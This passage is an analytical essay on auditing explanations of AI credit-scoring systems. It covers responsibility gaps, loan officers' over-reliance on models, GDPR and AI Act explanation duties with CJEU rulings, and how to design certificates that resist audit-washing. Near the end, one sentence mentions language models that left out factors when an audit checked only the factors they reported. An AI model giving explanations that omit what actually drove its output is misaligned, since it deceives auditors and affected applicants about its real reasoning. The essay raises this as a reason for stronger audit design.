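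Honesty also becomes difficult when an explanation has to be short. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends putting interpretability ahead of completeness, and even ahead of realism. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* makes the related argument that a simplified explanation can work like an idealized scientific model, which misrepresents its target in some respects but still helps people understand it. But an idealization is harmless only if what it leaves out doesn't matter for the purpose, and the officer's purpose is to find errors. A short explanation that leaves out the outdated debt figure fails, even if it conveys well how the model generally works.

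Baum, Mantel and colleagues suggest in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) showing the most relevant considerations first and more on request. To check whether this works in a five-minute review, an auditor can put the decisive entry on the second screen in some of the files with planted errors and record how many officers open that screen.

### Who answers for the decision

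The same paper gives the fullest argument for the responsibility heading. In its example, a company's automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last because she is a Black woman. April has suffered discrimination, but no person excluded her, so there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues argue for closing it because people who can be blamed have an incentive to be careful, and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology or amends from someone.

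Baum and colleagues argue that the developers and the managers who bought the system didn't make the decision about April, so they could only be responsible for it indirectly, through some earlier fault. Often there is no such fault. So many people contributed that it is hard to single anyone out, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result, and they may even have built the least biased system possible. The company therefore often needs a human in the loop. In the example this is Herbert, a human resources manager, who receives the system's recommendation and makes the decision himself.

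Herbert must also meet an epistemic condition. He must be in a position to know what he is doing under the relevant description. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes a neighbour, that person is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert has good grounds to trust the system, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation that reveals the role of her race would put him in a position to know that he is discriminating.

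The argument is strongest where the system's recommendation differs from Herbert's judgment. Suppose he ranks April among his top three and the system doesn't. The system's ranking may be biased, or it may reflect a pattern of people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons are good but not conclusive, so without an explanation it would be arbitrary to follow either his ranking or the system's. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it matches Herbert's judgment, and undermines his responsibility in disagreements like this one.

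They favour explanations that give reasons because the reasons show what a disagreement is about. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of April's degree and as a sign that April lacks integrity. Herbert accepts the first point, but he has low morals and considers a rich and well-connected family an asset. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he couldn't tell which role the bribe had played.

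Baum and colleagues claim only that such explanations are often the most suitable way to secure responsibility, and they allow exceptions when stakes are low or time pressure is extreme. They also concede that Herbert could rely on track records if his own clearly differs from the system's. A loan officer could sometimes do the same, because the lender knows how approved loans turned out.

The experiments on reliance reveal a bigger limitation of the epistemic condition, which requires only that officers be in a position to know. An officer who gets a good explanation but still follows a wrong recommendation is blameworthy, so the gap is closed, but the applicant still gets the wrong decision. A lender could therefore meet the condition even with over-reliance at 85%.

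Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current methods cannot reveal a system's reasons. On one kind of view, a reason explanation refers to the causes or dispositions behind an action, but it is unclear how an opaque model's causes or dispositions could amount to treating something as counting in favour of a decision. On the other kind, the explanation shows what made the decision seem good from the decision-maker's own perspective, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognizable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks these models have none, prefers the term "causal explanations", and warns that talk of reasons may lead to over-reliance.

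The 2022 paper avoids much of Graff's objection because it uses "reason" in a thin sense, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output, without any awareness. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, also defends explaining outputs by a system's reasons, starting from how well such systems work for us. But a loan officer who reads "the system's reasons" may not understand the word in this thin sense. An auditor can test this by showing two groups the same content, described to one as the system's reasons and to the other as factors that changed the score, and comparing how often each group follows wrong recommendations.

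Buijsman offers lenders a way to avoid the problem. At one health insurer, a system pays out claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. A lender could likewise let its model approve clear cases and have officers decide the others without seeing a score. The officers would have their own reasons for every refusal, and nobody would need to explain the model to them. They might still guess that they received a file because the model had not approved it, so the auditor should check whether they refuse the same file more often when the model passes it to them than when they receive it at random.

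### From deciding to overseeing

Sterz, Baum and colleagues later argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A loan officer, for example, must be able to overrule the system, know enough about the case, stay attentive and want to catch errors. An explanation mainly helps with knowledge, so a better one may change little if overriding the system requires a manager's signature or officers have to clear forty files a day.

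It is also doubtful whether overseers without real power are responsible for what happens. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The researchers warn against making overseers scapegoats.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) further revises this account by distinguishing a human in the loop from an overseer. A human in the loop is someone the process needs to reach a decision, such as an officer who must approve every loan. An overseer stands outside a process that would run without them, and can stop or change it. Someone who approves everything without thinking is in the loop but provides no oversight. In 2022, Baum and colleagues had called the human in the loop "ideally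 positioned" to notice that a system malfunctions. Baum and Laux warn that taking part in the process can make a person lose the critical distance that oversight requires.

They accept that one person sometimes has to do both jobs, and suggest two remedies. An independent reviewer can examine patterns across many decisions, and the system can flag where the officer's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. An auditor should therefore ask who, apart from the officers, reviews the overrides, and whether that person can change anything. Baum and Laux admit that a threshold for effective oversight is hard to set because there is no established standard for "safe enough".

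### Discrimination and the right to contest

Baum and colleagues think an explanation can often reveal indirect use of a protected attribute. If an explanation names April's college, hobbies and zip code as decisive, Herbert may realize that the college is historically Black and that her neighbourhood is mostly Black. Whether a reader notices this depends on what they already know, so the auditor should include some files in which a proxy like this affected the result and count how many officers become suspicious.

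Reading explanations one at a time is often not enough to reveal a difference between groups. In another invented example, a lender refuses 10% of men and 20% of women with similar incomes, debts and payment records, because its model also counts part-time work slightly against applicants and more of the women work part-time. Every refusal letter truthfully names existing debt as the main reason, since debt matters more than part-time work in each case. An applicant could not discover the difference from a letter, and neither could an officer who sees only the main reason.

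Comparing outcomes would reveal that women do worse, but not that part-time work is the cause. Baum and colleagues also point out that developers often lack data on protected attributes, and that overall statistics can look fine while a smaller group fares badly. The philosopher Krishnan, whom Buijsman cites, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias without any explanation. The auditor needs both outcome data and explanations, and may have to ask a sample of applicants for their gender or ethnicity, with their consent.

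Philosophers disagree about whether people have a general moral right to explanation. Buijsman draws on arguments that people need explanations to speak up for their own interests and to shape their lives. According to a summary by MINT Research (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An auditor doesn't have to settle this to find out whether a given letter lets people contest a refusal.

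Buijsman distinguishes objections to faulty data, to missing information and to the reasoning. Information about the system's purpose, inputs and error rates can help people object to the system as a whole, but someone who disputes only the reasoning has to know what it was. The auditor can give applicants refusal letters for invented applications, some of which contain a mistake of one of these kinds, and ask them to write an objection if they see grounds for one. A good letter leads people to object to the actual mistake and prompts fewer objections where there is none. The auditor should then submit the valid objections to the lender's complaints office, because even a clear letter gives people no way to contest a decision if the office never changes any.

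## Checking legal duties and deciding what a certificate can say

Langer and colleagues want auditors to consider every legal requirement, and they say that a system is neither trustworthy nor explainable if it cannot be shown to be lawful. This is reasonable for "trustworthy" but wrong for "explainable", since an unlawful system can still be easy to explain.

Explainability matters for legal compliance mostly because some laws require explanations, so a lender that can't explain why it refused a loan may be breaking the law. The auditor should test those duties together with the other requirements for explanations, and report on legal basis, security and data retention separately. Otherwise a lender could offset poor explanations in its refusal letters with good data security.

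The Cybersecurity Act, with its voluntary certification scheme, belongs in the separate report. Langer and colleagues regretted the lack of binding security rules for intelligent systems, and the AI Act has since filled part of that gap. Article 15 of the AI Act (in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, though this duty does not apply before December 2027.

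### When a human signs the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Langer and colleagues wrote that Article 22 does not apply if a human checks the decision for correctness and plausibility. On that reading, a lender could avoid the article by having an officer check each refusal.

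The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its clients made the actual decisions.

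In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision by calculating a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

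The exception in the 2021 paper still holds, but an auditor can no longer accept a signature as proof that it applies. The CJEU ruled on a score that one company supplies to another, and it did not define adequate human review. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning covers a lender's own model and officers. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority likened AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

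An auditor can measure how strongly loan officers draw on a score. Suppose they refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. They might have refused most of them anyway, so the auditor gives the same files to comparable officers who don't see the scores. If those officers refuse 60, the scores account for a net 35 refusals, but if they refuse 93, the scores hardly matter. The CJEU set no threshold for strong influence, so the auditor should report the difference and leave the legal conclusion to a lawyer. If the lender buys its scores, the audit also has to include the agency that supplies them.

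### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

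An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK went to court again, and an expert drew up a list of what she should receive. It included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

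The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, but it did not adopt this list as the minimum. People must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision, and a controller (the organization responsible for the processing) cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let people express their view and contest the decision.

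Most of these points translate into checks.

| What the controller must do | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Explain the procedure actually applied | Rerun a sample of past decisions on the model version that produced them, and compare the results with the letters |
| Make clear which personal data went into the decision | Give readers a letter and a list of ten kinds of data, and have them mark the ones that the model used |
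| Be concise and intelligible | Test the letter on typical applicants, and fail any letter that consists of a formula |
| Enable people to contest the decision | Have applicants write objections to letters that contain known mistakes |
| Send disputed trade secrets to an authority or court | Look for cases in which the controller withheld information and never submitted it |

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement as well as a technical one. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was easy to understand, but if the actual profiling worked differently, it described the wrong calculation. CK could hardly have discovered the mismatch from the account alone. The expert's list therefore suits an auditor's needs better than an applicant's. An auditor can work with formulas and comparison scores, then check that the short letter agrees with them.

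The CJEU also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose the lender refuses everyone with a risk score above 6. The earlier applicant's four weaknesses add up to 9.5, and the letter, based on baseline Shapley, lists late payments and credit inquiries. Correcting either of these alone would leave the score at 6.5 or 7, and the lender would still refuse. Normal utilization alone, which the letter doesn't list, would have lowered the score to 5.5 and led to an approval.

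A lender that follows the CJEU's suggestion should therefore run the altered applications through the model instead of inferring their outcomes from a ranking. It also needs a fixed rule for which alterations to report, since Hinns and colleagues showed how choosing freely among them can hide the role of gender.

A controller who believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where access would compromise a business secret. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the same material earlier, but has no power to decide what the person receives.

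### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. Annex III of the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer here is the lender, so this duty protects the lender rather than the applicant. The provider's instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider might argue that it has nothing to describe if the system lacks this ability.

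Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. A training slide might make loan officers aware of over-reliance without reducing it, and Article 14 sets no maximum rate of over-reliance. Article 9 comes closest to setting a limit, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. An auditor can ask the provider for its threshold on over-reliance. The lack of one is worth reporting, even if the Act doesn't clearly require it.

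Article 86 is the provision that helps applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the systems in Annex III. People who are significantly affected by such a decision, and consider the effect adverse, can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc asked what the right could add if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. One answer is that Article 86 can also cover decisions that aren't solely automated, such as a refusal by a loan officer who actually reviewed the file.

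It also calls for a different explanation. A list of the model's most important inputs doesn't describe the system's role and may not include the officer's reasons. If the model recommended approval but the officer refused because a payslip looked forged, an accurate explanation of the model's score would be misleading as an explanation of the refusal. Auditors should compare letters with the officers' notes from the time of the decision as well as with the model.

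The CJEU has been asked how much detail Article 86 requires. According to *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, a Bulgarian court hearing a dispute over phone bills has asked whether customers may learn which algorithm calculated their invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. EU Law Radar reproduces a question from another case about whether an expert's verification of the AI's result is enough. It shouldn't be, because an expert's approval gives the affected person nothing to contest. The European consumer organization BEUC also argues, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. But these cases may not settle how much detail is required. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither could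 yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. Phone billing is also not among the uses in Annex III.

### Whether Article 86 moved

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

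The regulation neither amends Article 86 of the Act (Chapter IX, Section 4) nor gives it a new date of application. The article therefore still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date.

Applicants may still gain little from it for now. Article 6(2), which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in a postponed section, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

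Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it says that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers all of "this Regulation" except its prohibitions, not just the postponed sections. Read literally, this means that a bank that bought its credit model in 2025 and never changes the design would never owe an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

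No court has yet confirmed this reading. Until one rules, an auditor should record when the system reached the market and what has changed since, and rely mainly on the GDPR, whose duties already apply.

### Who checks compliance

The AI Act doesn't create the independent audit that Langer and colleagues had in mind, at least not for loans. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit assessment and recruitment, assess themselves through a procedure called "internal control". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks its design and development process.

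Biometric systems, listed in point 1, can need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. A provider that has fully applied the official European standards can choose between self-assessment and a notified body. The provider must use a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has applied only part of them. Systems in products such as medical devices follow the procedure for the product, which often involves an outside assessor too. The outside assessor examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

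Both procedures concern the provider's duties, whereas Article 86 places a duty on the deployer, so a credit model could pass its assessment without anyone reading a refusal letter. This leaves room for a voluntary explainability certificate, which a lender could require before buying a model.

### Standards without a pass mark

A certificate needs a standard, and existing standards mostly concern what a developer should provide or document. IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering association IEEE, comes closest to a test. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users and accident investigators. One of the higher levels for users requires a function that explains the system's latest action on request. An assessor can check that the function exists, but the grade doesn't depend on how many users understand the explanation.

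The international specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, describes objectives and methods for explainability. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, so a certificate under it covers the organization, not any particular explanation. Langer and colleagues hoped that audits would lead to DIN norms, the German national standards. In 2023, DIN published DIN SPEC 92001-3 on explainability, but a DIN SPEC needs less consensus than a full norm. Legislators cited delays in the European standards for the AI Act as a reason for postponing its high-risk rules.

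None of the published documents specifies what share of readers must understand an explanation or sets a minimum score for faithfulness. A single figure for all systems would make little sense, because a misunderstood film recommendation does less harm than a misunderstood loan refusal. A standard could instead specify who helps set the figure and what evidence they consider, and require them to publish it before the test.

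### A certificate for one version and one group

"This system is explainable" is not something an auditor can truthfully certify. Here is an invented certificate that an auditor could defend:

> In November 2026 we tested the refusal letters that the lender produces with credit model 4.2 and letter template 7. Of 400 recent applicants for consumer credit, 336 (84%) correctly identified the main reasons for an invented refusal. The pass mark, which we published in advance, was 80%. In 490 of 500 past refusals (98%, pass mark 95%), the letter named the factors whose correction would have lowered the risk score most. We did not test business loans, letters in other languages or whether the model is fair. This certificate lapses after one year, or earlier if the lender changes the model or the template.

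A test with more participants gives a more precise result. With 84 correct answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 90%, so the true share could easily be below the pass mark. With 336 out of 400, the share is the same, but the interval runs from about 80% to 87%, and its lower end just reaches the pass mark. A certificate should require the lower end to reach the pass mark. Otherwise lenders would have a reason to prefer small tests, where luck affects the result more.

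A certificate that covers both results can also support a statement that separate audits couldn't. If the two rates hold for the lender's letters in general, at most 16% of refused applicants misunderstand their letter and at most 2% get an inaccurate one, so at least 82% get an accurate letter that they understand.

A certificate should cover only one version of a model, because a certificate for last year's model is no evidence about this year's letters. This limit is inconvenient for a lender that retrains its model every month. A sensible compromise is to repeat the automatic faithfulness tests after each retraining, and the tests with people only when the wording changes or the model starts using new kinds of data. This requires good records, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for logs of the model version, the data, the outputs and the human decisions.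 The cryptographic commitment that Yadav and colleagues proposed could help outsiders confirm that the lender still uses the certified model.

The GDPR already has a voluntary scheme that could cover such a certificate. Under Article 42, a supervisory authority or an accredited body can certify that the processing of personal data meets approved criteria. The certificate is valid for at most three years, and the controller remains fully responsible for complying with the law. Criteria based on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would fit this scheme well. A private auditor could certify more, including the tests with loan officers, but the weight of that certificate would depend entirely on the auditor's reputation.

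### Independence and audit-washing

Langer and colleagues see a particular advantage in audits by independent third parties, because legislators could make such audits compulsory or attach legal benefits to passing them. Independence also matters because whoever chooses the measure of faithfulness, the reference profile, the test readers and the pass mark can often determine the result, and a provider that assesses itself makes all of these choices.

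But hiring an outside auditor is not enough. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, warn that a poorly designed audit can hide problems and lend legitimacy to a harmful system. A weak certificate could be worse for a refused applicant than no certificate, because a complaints officer who sees it may take objections less seriously, and a regulator with little time may inspect a different lender.

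Goodman and Trehu want audits to be clear about who conducts them, what they cover and which standards they use. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* gives a similar list and adds access rights, corrective action and the level of disclosure. The invented certificate meets several of these requirements. They help people recognize a weak audit, but only if they read more than the word "certified".

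Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They argue that writing more audit standards is insufficient and even harmful, because AI changes quickly and inconsistent standards multiply. They propose a permanent board that would develop audit methods and keep them up to date. The case for such a board is strong for audits of explanations, because a lender can learn to satisfy a fixed test, as the language models did when they left out factors in an audit that concentrated on the ones they reported. But the claim of harm goes too far, because even a modest standard that required a pass mark to be set in advance would be better than none.

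Even with a board, auditors would still have a financial reason to please their clients. If lenders choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor will lose business to a lenient one. A regulator or an industry fund could assign the auditors instead, and pay them the same fee whether or not the lender passes. Lenders should also have to register each audit before it begins and publish its result. Otherwise a lender could commission three audits, fail two of them and show applicants only the third.
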